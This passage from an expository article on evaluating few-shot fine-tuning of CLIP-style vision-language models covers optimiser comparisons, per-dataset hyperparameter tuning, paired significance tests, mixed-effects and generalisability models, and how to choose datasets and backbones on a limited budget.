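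Hwang and colleagues stress that the CLIP models still had the largest losses in accuracy at the small learning rate, but the LAION-2B model nevertheless finished ahead of the ImageNet-1K model. Before fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model averaged 61.5% on the eight datasets and the ImageNet-1K model 42.7%. Fine-tuning with SGD reversed their order, leaving them at 23.4% and 44.0%. After fine-tuning with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model was at 56.7% and the ImageNet-1K model at no more than about 46%.

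The same happens with the zero-shot versions. After fine-tuning with SGD, the ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION-2B scored 16.1%, below the 19.0% of the one pretrained on LAION-400M. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model scored 50.9% and the LAION-400M model 48.0%, the same order as before fine-tuning. The paper's warning about the largest pretraining datasets therefore holds for the SGD recipe, and someone using the usual CLIP recipe would still do better to start from the LAION-2B model.

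### Can both results be right?

Mrabah and colleagues found that SGD works and Adam fails, while in ImageNet-RIB SGD did great damage and AdamW did little. Apart from the batch size, 64 images in both studies, the set-ups have little in common:

| | Mrabah and colleagues | Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SGD learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Momentum with SGD | none, or an average of past gradients | 0.9 |
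| Adam or AdamW learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.001 and 0.00001 |
| Passes over the training images | 30 | 10 |
| Training images | 10 to 16,000 | 7,500 or more |
| Number of updates | 30 to 7,500 | about 1,200 or more |
| Accuracy measured on | the dataset used for training | the seven other datasets |

The last row means the results don't strictly conflict, since a model can learn its new task well and still lose accuracy elsewhere. Differences in the amount of data don't explain much, because the ranges overlap.

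Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, widens the gap between the two versions of SGD. The version that Mrabah and colleagues used averages the gradients, so momentum doesn't lengthen the steps. The more common version adds them up, and a momentum setting of 0.9 can then make the steps up to ten times as long. If Hwang and colleagues used the common version, their SGD steps were up to 100 times as long as those of Mrabah and colleagues for the same gradients.

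Step size may therefore be the common cause. SGD worked with short steps in one study but did damage with long steps in the other. Adam did badly at a step size of 0.0001 and worse at 0.001, while AdamW at 0.00001 did little harm. This is an inference from comparing the two papers, and neither tests it.

One experiment by Hwang and colleagues is evidence that step size isn't the whole explanation. They fine-tuned the LAION-2B model with SGD at learning rates down to 0.00005, for 25 passes through the training data instead of 10. The damage came later, but once the model had fitted its training images, the robustness change was still well below the −5.5 of a model pretrained on labelled photographs. By the ratios Mrabah and colleagues measured, an AdamW step at a learning rate of 0.00001 is about as long as an SGD step at 0.001 or 0.002. SGD at 0.00005 takes shorter steps than AdamW at 0.00001,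 even with momentum, yet it did more damage.

Adam moves all the weights by similar amounts, whereas SGD mostly moves those with large gradients, so the two may reach different solutions even if their steps are equally long. Testing this would require running both optimisers with steps of equal length and measuring accuracy on the training task and the other datasets.

### Tuning on the target dataset

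Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023) gave an earlier warning about shared training choices in *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, which examined adapters. Besides the learning rate and length of training, these methods have settings of their own, such as CLIP-Adapter's scale $\alpha$. According to the paper, earlier studies had apparently chosen the settings separately for each dataset, using its test images or a large extra set of labelled ones, neither of which is available to someone with four labelled images per class.

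To test the methods without that help, they found each method's best settings for each dataset using the whole test set, then trained the method on another dataset with those settings. They compared the results with a linear classifier that starts from CLIP's text vectors and uses one recipe for all datasets. CLIP-Adapter, Tip-Adapter and TaskRes did up to 21% worse than the linear classifier when their settings came from a different dataset. These methods needed tuning on each target dataset to beat it reliably.

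Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues then gave each method one fixed setting for all 11 datasets. These are the average accuracies with a ResNet-50 backbone:

| Method | 1 image per class | 4 images | 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 57.71% | 57.71% | 57.71% |
| Linear classifier, random start | 30.42% | 51.69% | 67.54% |
| Linear classifier, started from text vectors | 61.28% | 67.98% | 74.37% |
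| CLIP-Adapter | 58.43% | 66.18% | 73.35% |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 60.29% | 65.32% | 71.40% |
| TaskRes (enhanced version) | 61.44% | 68.35% | 74.42% |
| CLAP | 62.79% | 69.13% | 74.57% |

Most of the adapters fell below the simple classifier, and TaskRes stayed ahead by less than half a point. Linear probing, like full fine-tuning, had a poor reputation in few-shot work largely because researchers had trained it in a way that didn't suit it. Starting from random numbers instead of CLIP's text vectors lowers accuracy by 31 points with one image per class and 16 points with four. When the classifier starts from the text vectors, it beats zero-shot CLIP with a single image per class, so the rule of thumb that zero-shot CLIP is worth about four labelled images per class would be quite different.

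Their own method, CLAP, trains the same linear classifier but adds a penalty $\lambda_c\lVert w_c-t_c\rVert^2$ for moving a class's vector $w_c$ away from its text vector $t_c$. The strength $\lambda_c$ is the average probability that zero-shot CLIP gives to the right class on that class's training images. CLAP therefore stays closer to the text for classes that CLIP already recognises, and the penalty doesn't need tuning on extra images.

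Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues also repeated the standard view that full fine-tuning overfits small datasets, but their tables include a counterexample. With four ImageNet images per class for training and four more for deciding when to stop, full fine-tuning of ViT-B/16 scored 69.9%, against 68.7% for zero-shot CLIP, and averaged about a point higher on the four ImageNet variants. They took these figures from the paper on FLYP, a fine-tuning method that, according to Hwang and colleagues, uses AdamW with a learning rate around 0.00001.

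### One setting for every dataset

Some later studies have used fixed settings. Zanella and Ben Ayed kept the same settings for low-rank fine-tuning across all datasets and numbers of images. Mrabah and colleagues kept each method's settings the same across datasets, backbones and training set sizes. Ben Ayed co-authored both papers and the one that introduced CLAP, so this shows a change of practice in one group more than across the field.

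A fixed setting stops researchers from adjusting a method to each test set, but they may still have chosen it by looking at results on the same 11 datasets. It can also favour one method over another. When Mrabah and colleagues compared optimisers with the setting strictly fixed, a value of 0.0001 worked well for SGD but very badly for Adam.

Another option is to tune every method on a few labelled images held back from training. Those images then count towards the method's total number of labelled images, since a method without tuning could have trained on them. When Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues compared methods this way, Tip-Adapter with one training image and one tuning image per class reached 63.3%, and the linear classifier trained on both images reached 64.9%. With 16 training images and four tuning images per class, the two were nearly equal, at 75.1% and 75.0%.

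## How many datasets and models are enough, and how should results be combined?

Researchers usually combine results from several datasets by averaging them. The average can rise even when accuracy consistently falls on some of the datasets, as happened in an experiment with CLIP. In *Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences*, Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2026) had a large generative model rate the similarity of pairs of dog photographs, then used low-rank fine-tuning of both encoders to teach CLIP to reproduce the ratings. They wanted to improve image search, and with ViT-B/16 a search score for dog breeds outside the training data rose from 22 to 60 out of 100.

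CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was measured on 12 datasets with four backbones to check that it could still classify. The table gives the changes in percentage points. FER2013 contains photographs of faces sorted by emotion. The last backbone is the L/14 model with larger input images.

| Backbone | Average change | Standard deviation across datasets | Datasets that improved | CIFAR-10 | FER2013 | EuroSAT |
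|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | −1.4 | 0.9 | 0 of 12 | −2.1 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | +0.5 | 1.4 | 7 of 12 | −0.8 | −1.4 | +3.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | +1.2 | 1.8 | 10 of 12 | −0.2 | −2.3 | +4.8 |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | +0.7 | 2.2 | 8 of 12 | −0.3 | −1.9 | +4.1 |

Average accuracy rose on three of the four backbones, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 and FER2013, a dataset of faces, fell on all four. Ghiasvand and colleagues report these drops in an appendix, but their abstract gives only an average. On ViT-B/16, nearly all of the average gain comes from the two datasets of satellite and aerial images, and the average change on the other ten is close to zero.

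A paper should therefore report the change on every dataset alongside the average, standard deviation and worst case. For ViT-B/16 that would be "+0.5 on average, standard deviation 1.4, from −1.4 to +3.1". The lowest of 12 noisy numbers is partly low by chance, so the worst case should be interpreted with care. The L/14 model with larger images lost the most accuracy on tumour detection, falling from 60.7% to 57.5% on a task where guessing gives 50%. Its loss on FER2013 was smaller but is better evidence of harm, because the other three backbones also lost accuracy there.

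Averaging accuracy across datasets also gives every percentage point the same weight. Raising accuracy from 94% to 95% on everyday objects removes a sixth of the errors, while raising it from 23% to 24% on aircraft removes one in 77.

### What counts as one unit

The result of averaging depends on whether each dataset or each test example counts equally. For example, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, tested nine text search systems on 30 datasets, scoring each system from 0 to 100 by how well it ranked relevant documents. ReasonEmbed, which is built for questions that take reasoning, had the best score on 9 of the 12 datasets in the reasoning benchmark BRIGHT. But on Quora, where the task is to find duplicate questions, it scored 48.5, while the other systems scored between 77 and 90.

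Qwen3, a general-purpose system, is ahead of it by 2.3 points if every dataset counts equally, and by about 23 points if every query counts equally. Quora has 10,000 queries, nearly a quarter of the total, while the 12 BRIGHT datasets together have 3%. Both averages are correct, but neither shows that Qwen3 is 17 points ahead on one group of datasets and 15 points behind on another.

Few-shot papers weight the 11 datasets equally. Equal weighting is usually the better choice because people care more about performance on new datasets than on new images from old ones. But small datasets then count as much as large ones, even though their scores are noisier.

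### Paired tests

An average gain could come from luck in the choice of datasets. Paired tests can check for this by comparing two methods on the same datasets, so that each dataset's difficulty cancels out.

The sign test is the simplest. Suppose a new method beats an old one on 9 of 11 datasets. If neither method were better overall, each dataset would be like a coin flip, and there would be $2^{11}=2{,}048$ equally likely patterns of wins and losses. Of these, 55 have nine wins, 11 have ten wins and one has eleven:

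$$\frac{55+11+1}{2048}=0.033$$

A two-sided test also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction, so $p\approx0.065$, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Ten wins would give $p\approx0.012$, so a method needs at least ten wins on 11 datasets to pass.

In Ghiasvand and colleagues' experiment, 10 gains out of 12 on ViT-L/14 give $p=0.04$, and 7 out of 12 on ViT-B/16 give $p=0.77$. All 12 results on ViT-B/32 are losses, which gives $p=0.0005$, so the strongest evidence in the table is that the training harmed zero-shot accuracy on that backbone.

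The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses some information about the size of the differences, which the sign test ignores. It ranks the differences from smallest to largest in absolute value and adds up the ranks of the gains and losses separately. For ViT-B/16, the gains add up to 51.5 and the losses to 26.5. You would expect 39 each if there were no real difference. The p-value is about 0.3, which is lower than the sign test's because the two largest changes were gains, but still far from convincing.

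Papers usually compare a new method with many others. With ten independent comparisons and a limit of 0.05 for each, a method that is no better than any rival has a 40% chance of at least one "significant" difference. Holm's procedure corrects for this. It sorts the ten p-values and requires the smallest to be below $0.05/10$, the next below $0.05/9$, and so on, stopping at the first failure. With the sign test on 11 datasets, winning on ten ($p=0.012$) would fail the first step, and only winning on all 11 would pass it.

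Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, use the Wilcoxon test with Holm's correction to compare ways of choosing benchmark datasets, and report some p-values below $10^{-32}$. They ran the test on 200 random samples, each containing 80% of the same datasets. Because the samples overlap heavily, the p-values mostly reflect how many samples were drawn, and drawing 2,000 would make them smaller still without adding any datasets.

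CoOp, a few-shot method, learns a prompt of 16 vectors with 512 numbers each. In *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases*, Tonoy, Ghiasvand and colleagues (2026) replaced this prompt with the product of two thin matrices, cutting the trainable numbers from 8,192 to 2,112. They ran the base-to-new test on seven datasets with 1, 4 and 16 images per class. The smaller prompt had a higher harmonic mean than CoOp in all 21 combinations of dataset and training set size on ViT-B/16, and in 17 of 21 on ResNet-50.

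The 21 combinations for ViT-B/16 come from only seven datasets, and a method that suits flowers with 4 images will probably suit flowers with 16. Counting each dataset once gives seven wins out of seven, with $p=0.016$ in a two-sided sign test. Treating the combinations as independent would instead give a p-value of about one in a million. The result by dataset is still good evidence, and 0.016 is the lowest p-value this test can give with seven datasets.

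A high p-value doesn't show that two methods are equally good. Tonoy and colleagues call their prompt and a version of CoOp with a similar number of parameters "statistically indistinguishable" on ordinary accuracy at 4 and 16 images per class, but they note in the appendix that the standard deviations don't establish equivalence. To show equivalence, you would choose a margin in advance, such as one percentage point, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it.

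### Eleven much-used datasets are not a random sample

These tests assume that the datasets are independent draws from the population you want to know about. The 11 standard datasets fit this assumption poorly for three reasons.

Most of the 11 datasets are alike. Eight are on Fang and colleagues' list of datasets made of web pictures, and five test whether a model can distinguish varieties of one thing (pets, cars, flowers, dishes or aircraft). Suppose that 30% of the variance in gains across datasets is shared by all datasets of web photographs. Then 11 such datasets would estimate the average gain over all kinds of images only as precisely as 2.75 datasets chosen at random from all kinds. Even with unlimited web datasets, the equivalent number would rise only to 3.3.

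Researchers have also developed their methods on these 11 datasets for years. When they choose settings by looking at results on the same datasets, as Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues suspected had happened in several papers, those results are no longer an independent test of the method.

Finally, readers mostly see the methods that did well. Suppose 20 groups, a small number for this field, each try an idea that makes no difference on balance. Each group has a 3.3% chance of beating the baseline on at least nine of 11 datasets, and the chance that at least one group does so is 49%. If only that group publishes, the literature contains a method that beat the baseline by luck.

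Gusev and Zaytsev warn of a related bias. When researchers can choose a benchmark's datasets, the apparent winner may result from that choice. Tonoy and colleagues, for example, use seven datasets but leave out EuroSAT, where methods have often had unusually large gains or losses.

A p-value from the 11 datasets is still useful as a minimum standard. If a method can't pass a sign test on the datasets everyone uses for development, there is little reason to think it is better elsewhere.

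### Why datasets cannot replace models

The earlier worked example assumed that a method's gain varies with a standard deviation of 5 points across datasets, 3 across models and 2 from the interaction. If you test every one of $D$ datasets with every one of $M$ models, each source of variation averages out over its own number of draws:

$$\text{standard deviation of the average gain}=\sqrt{\frac{25}{D}+\frac{9}{M}+\frac{4}{DM}}$$

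(This leaves out the noise from the limited number of test images, which was tiny in the example.)

| Datasets | Models | Combinations to run | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.16 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 3.45 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3.43 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 3.16 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 2.37 |

With one model, going from 10 datasets to 100 takes ten times as many evaluations and lowers the uncertainty by 0.4 points. Adding more datasets can never bring it below 3 points, because the term $9/M$ doesn't depend on the number of datasets, $D$. Testing three models on three datasets takes nine evaluations and gives about the same uncertainty as testing one model on ten datasets.

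For a fixed number of combinations, the best ratio of datasets to models is the ratio of the two variances, $25/9$, or nearly three datasets per model. With 30 combinations, that means about nine datasets and three models. The right ratio depends on the method. CoOp's gains on base classes had a standard deviation of about 12 points across datasets, so testing it requires many more datasets per model. More models are needed for full fine-tuning, because the damage it caused in ImageNet-RIB differed between models by more than 30 points. The formula also assumes that the models are unrelated, so three sizes of OpenAI's CLIP provide much less information than three unrelated models.

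Three models are enough to improve the estimate of the average gain, but too few to estimate precisely how much the gain varies between models. If the gains on three models have a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 1.6 to 19 points. With ten datasets and an observed standard deviation of 5 points, the interval runs from about 3.4 to 9.1 points.

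Better estimates of the average gain also do little to help someone with one particular task. In the worked example, a 4-point gain from a single test left a 32% chance of a loss on a new dataset and model. If the 4 points were the average over ten datasets and three models, the chance would still be 27%, and with a perfectly known average it would be 26%. Most of the risk comes from variation between cases, and only a test on something close to your own task reduces that risk.

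### Mixed-effects models

The values 5, 3 and 2 are invented. Mixed-effects models, the standard way to estimate such numbers from real results, are regressions with two kinds of terms. Fixed effects represent the particular things you want to compare, such as two fine-tuning methods. Random effects represent things you treat as examples of a larger population, such as datasets, and the model estimates how much they vary.

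Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues used one for their 30 search datasets. Their model for the score of system $i$ on query $l$ of dataset $k$ is

$$y_{ikl}=\beta_0+\beta_i+\beta_j+\beta_{ij}+u_k+v_{kl}+\varepsilon_{ikl}$$

where $j$ is the kind of task, query or source text. The first four terms are fixed: an overall level, the system, the kind, and how well that system suits that kind. The random effect $u_k$ is the difficulty of the dataset, $v_{kl}$ is the extra difficulty of the query, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining noise. From the fitted model they compute each system's expected score on a dataset of average difficulty.

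This helps when some systems have run on only some of the datasets. A system that skipped the hard ones would have an inflated plain average, and the model corrects for that. But in this study every system ran on every query, so the difficulty terms cancel out of any comparison between two systems.

The equation lacks a random effect for each pairing of system and dataset. Without it, the model assumes that the gap between two systems is the same on every dataset of one kind, apart from noise. Online-community text, for example, includes Quora, a financial question set and seven BRIGHT datasets. ReasonEmbed beats Qwen3 on all seven BRIGHT datasets, by 17 to 34 points. But 88% of the queries are from Quora, so under this model Qwen3's estimated lead on online-community text is about 35 points. The error bar around that estimate will be narrow because the model treats 10,000 Quora queries as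 10,000 independent pieces of evidence about online communities, which is the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy the model was meant to prevent.

The remedy is to add another random effect, $w_{ik}$, for how much better or worse system $i$ does on dataset $k$ than expected from its average. In a study of fine-tuning, the data would be one accuracy for each combination of method, dataset, backbone and random sample of training images. The statistical model needs random effects for each method-dataset pair and each method-backbone pair. With only one backbone, the method-backbone effects can't be estimated, and no software will warn you if you leave them out.

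### Generalisability theory

Educational testers have long faced a similar problem, because a student's grade depends on the questions and the examiner as well as on the student. They use generalisability theory to work out how many questions and examiners they need. Hardy and colleagues applied it to 30,859 task attempts by AI agents. Their equation, unlike the search study's, includes terms for how well each model suits each scaffold and each benchmark.

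Their formula for reliability carries over to fine-tuning if you put datasets in place of tasks and backbones in place of scaffolds. Say you want to rank several methods:

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\sigma_P^2}{\sigma_P^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{PD}^2}{D}+\dfrac{\sigma_{PM}^2}{M}+\dfrac{\sigma_{PDM}^2}{DM}}$$

The numerator is the variance between the methods' true average gains. The other terms measure how much a method's lead over the others changes with the dataset, the backbone and the combination of the two. The formula leaves out dataset effects that help every method equally, because they can't change the ranking.

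Suppose the true averages have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the shifts from datasets, backbones and their combinations have standard deviations of 5, 3 and 2 points. With one backbone, reliability is 0.25 on ten datasets and $4/(4+9)=0.31$ on unlimited datasets. With three backbones and ten datasets, it is 0.42. Hardy and colleagues prove that, in general, adding more of anything never lowers reliability, but adding only tasks leads to a ceiling that depends on the number of scaffolds and benchmarks.

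They also found that spreading tasks over more benchmarks helps a great deal when ranking models on varied tasks. With the same total number of tasks, projected reliability was about 0.44 within one benchmark and 0.75 across nine. They estimate that planning this way could cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 83%. These figures are projections from a fitted model, whose scaffold terms are uncertain because most benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds.

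Reliability is also relative to a population, which Hardy and colleagues define as current agent benchmarks and scaffolds. High reliability within that population doesn't show that the benchmarks represent real uses of agents. Similarly, a model ranking that is very reliable on web photographs could be wrong for retina scans.

### Choosing a few datasets well

Testing every model on every dataset takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know which few datasets give the same ranking as a large collection. Gusev and Zaytsev tested this on three collections of published results: 35 methods on 112 time series datasets, 31 models on 57 language tasks, and 9 recommender systems on 30 datasets.

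They describe each dataset by features that don't depend on the competing models' performance, such as its size or simple statistics of its contents. Then they choose a subset and compare how the models rank on it with how they rank on all the datasets. One of their strategies, farthest-first, builds a varied set by starting with the dataset whose features are furthest from the average, then repeatedly adding the dataset furthest from all those already chosen.

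For time series, the ranking on five well-chosen datasets had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the ranking on all 112. Random subsets also did well, with an average correlation of about 0.92 across subsets of 2 to 20 datasets, compared with about 0.95 for farthest-first selection. The averages for language tasks were almost the same. For recommender systems, random subsets averaged 0.83, and no strategy beat them on this measure.

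Five datasets is also a typical number, and a study selects its datasets only once. The table gives the median number of datasets needed for a correlation of 0.90 across the strategies that reached it. "On average" uses the mean over the random trials, and "nearly always" uses the unfavourable end of the 95% interval.

| Collection | On average | Nearly always |
|---|---|---|
| Time series | 5 | 11 |
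| Language tasks | 5.5 | 12 |
| Recommender systems | 15 | more than 20 |

Choosing datasets by their features only works if those features reflect what makes models succeed or fail. In a simulation, farthest-first selection roughly halved the ranking error of random choice when the features were ideal, but was barely better than random when they carried no such information. For few-shot CLIP, reasonable candidates are zero-shot accuracy and Brahma and colleagues' measure of how well CLIP separates the classes. The kind of picture isn't a reasonable candidate, because it was a poor predictor of whether rankings carried over in Fang and colleagues' study.

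A subset can also have a high rank correlation and still get the top model wrong. On the language tasks, farthest-first with cosine distance gave the best overall ranking but scored worse than random choice at placing the top model (0.44 against 0.64, where 1 is perfect). Most of the order is easy to reproduce because the 31 models differ widely in quality. Papers on few-shot fine-tuning try to find the best of several almost tied methods, which is harder, and small subsets are least reliable for that.

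### A plan for a small budget

If you have a new fine-tuning method and can run perhaps 30 combinations of dataset and backbone, one sensible order of work is as follows.

1. Write down the datasets, the backbones, the prompt sentences, the number of random training samples, the baselines and the main comparison before running anything. Fix the training settings too, or fix the rule for tuning them and give every method the same number of tuning images. Ghiasvand and colleagues did something close to this. They tuned their method and its two main rivals over the same range of settings, on a separate set of dog photographs, and reused the chosen settings on textures, flowers, cars and pets. The results on those four therefore test the settings as well as the method.
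2. Reproduce each backbone's published zero-shot accuracy, for the reasons given in the section on backbones.
3. Run three contrasting datasets with two backbones from different families. The datasets could be everyday objects, where CLIP is already good, satellite images, where it has much to learn, and something that isn't from the web, such as tissue slides. With the illustrative values, these six combinations give a standard deviation of 3.7 points, close to the 3.4 for the usual 11 datasets with one backbone. They can also reveal that the gain changes sign on a different model, which the usual 11 combinations can't.
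4. If the gain varies a lot, find out where it fails before spending more. If it holds, extend the test to about ten datasets and three backbones.
5. Keep some of the budget for a second training recipe on a few combinations, since all the others share one.

If you go from the third step to the fourth only when the first six results look good, those six are too optimistic on average, as in the story of the 20 groups. To avoid this bias, you can report the two stages separately or calculate the final average from the new combinations alone. Dropping a dataset after seeing its result causes the same bias, so the paper should list any dataset you drop and give the reason.

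For most academic groups, adding a second backbone is probably the best use of extra money. In the example, going from one backbone to two on 11 datasets lowers the standard deviation from 3.4 to 2.6 and requires 11 more combinations.

### Limiting the claim to what was tested

Adding backbones raises a problem that Trott (2025) discusses for language models in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what a model's components do, usually in one or two models, and hope that their findings hold for others. Trott defines a model by its architecture, initial weights and training data, and points out that nobody knows what a representative sample of models would be. The same is true of vision-language models. There are only a few families, their developers copy from one another, and next year's models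 will differ from this year's. The standard deviation "across models" in the formulas above therefore describes a population that nobody has defined, so it makes sense to list each backbone's architecture, size, objective and pretraining data. Readers can then judge how similar their own model is to those tested.

Trott also argues that a finding can carry over between models in one respect and not in another. A component might do the same job in two models, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the weights. Trott tested two of these using attention heads, the parts of a language model that control which earlier words it draws on. He looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding word in four sizes of the Pythia model, with nine copies of each size trained from different random starting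 weights. These heads appeared at about the same time in every copy, after around 1,000 training steps, but their position in the network varied much more.

For a fine-tuning method, the corresponding list might be whether the gain is positive, how large it is, which classes it comes from, and whether the method still beats its rivals. Wang and colleagues' MERGETUNE had a positive gain on all four backbones, but the size of the gain and the classes it came from changed. Saying that the method "generalises to SigLIP 2" would therefore be true of the gain being positive, but not of its size or the classes it came from.

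Tonoy and colleagues word one conclusion more broadly than their evidence supports. They state in the abstract that their results come from seven few-shot benchmarks and two CLIP backbones, and they acknowledge in the conclusion that they analyzed only text-side prompts and left backbones beyond CLIP for future work. Yet just before that limitation, they write that CLIP prompt learning reduces to training one of the two matrices while the other stays fixed. That claim covers all prompt learning for CLIP, including methods that add learned vectors to the image encoder, which they didn't test. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that, on seven standard datasets, with OpenAI's ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 and one training recipe, text prompts with one matrix fixed were about as accurate as prompts with both trained, usually within a few tenths of a point and at worst within about 1.5 points.
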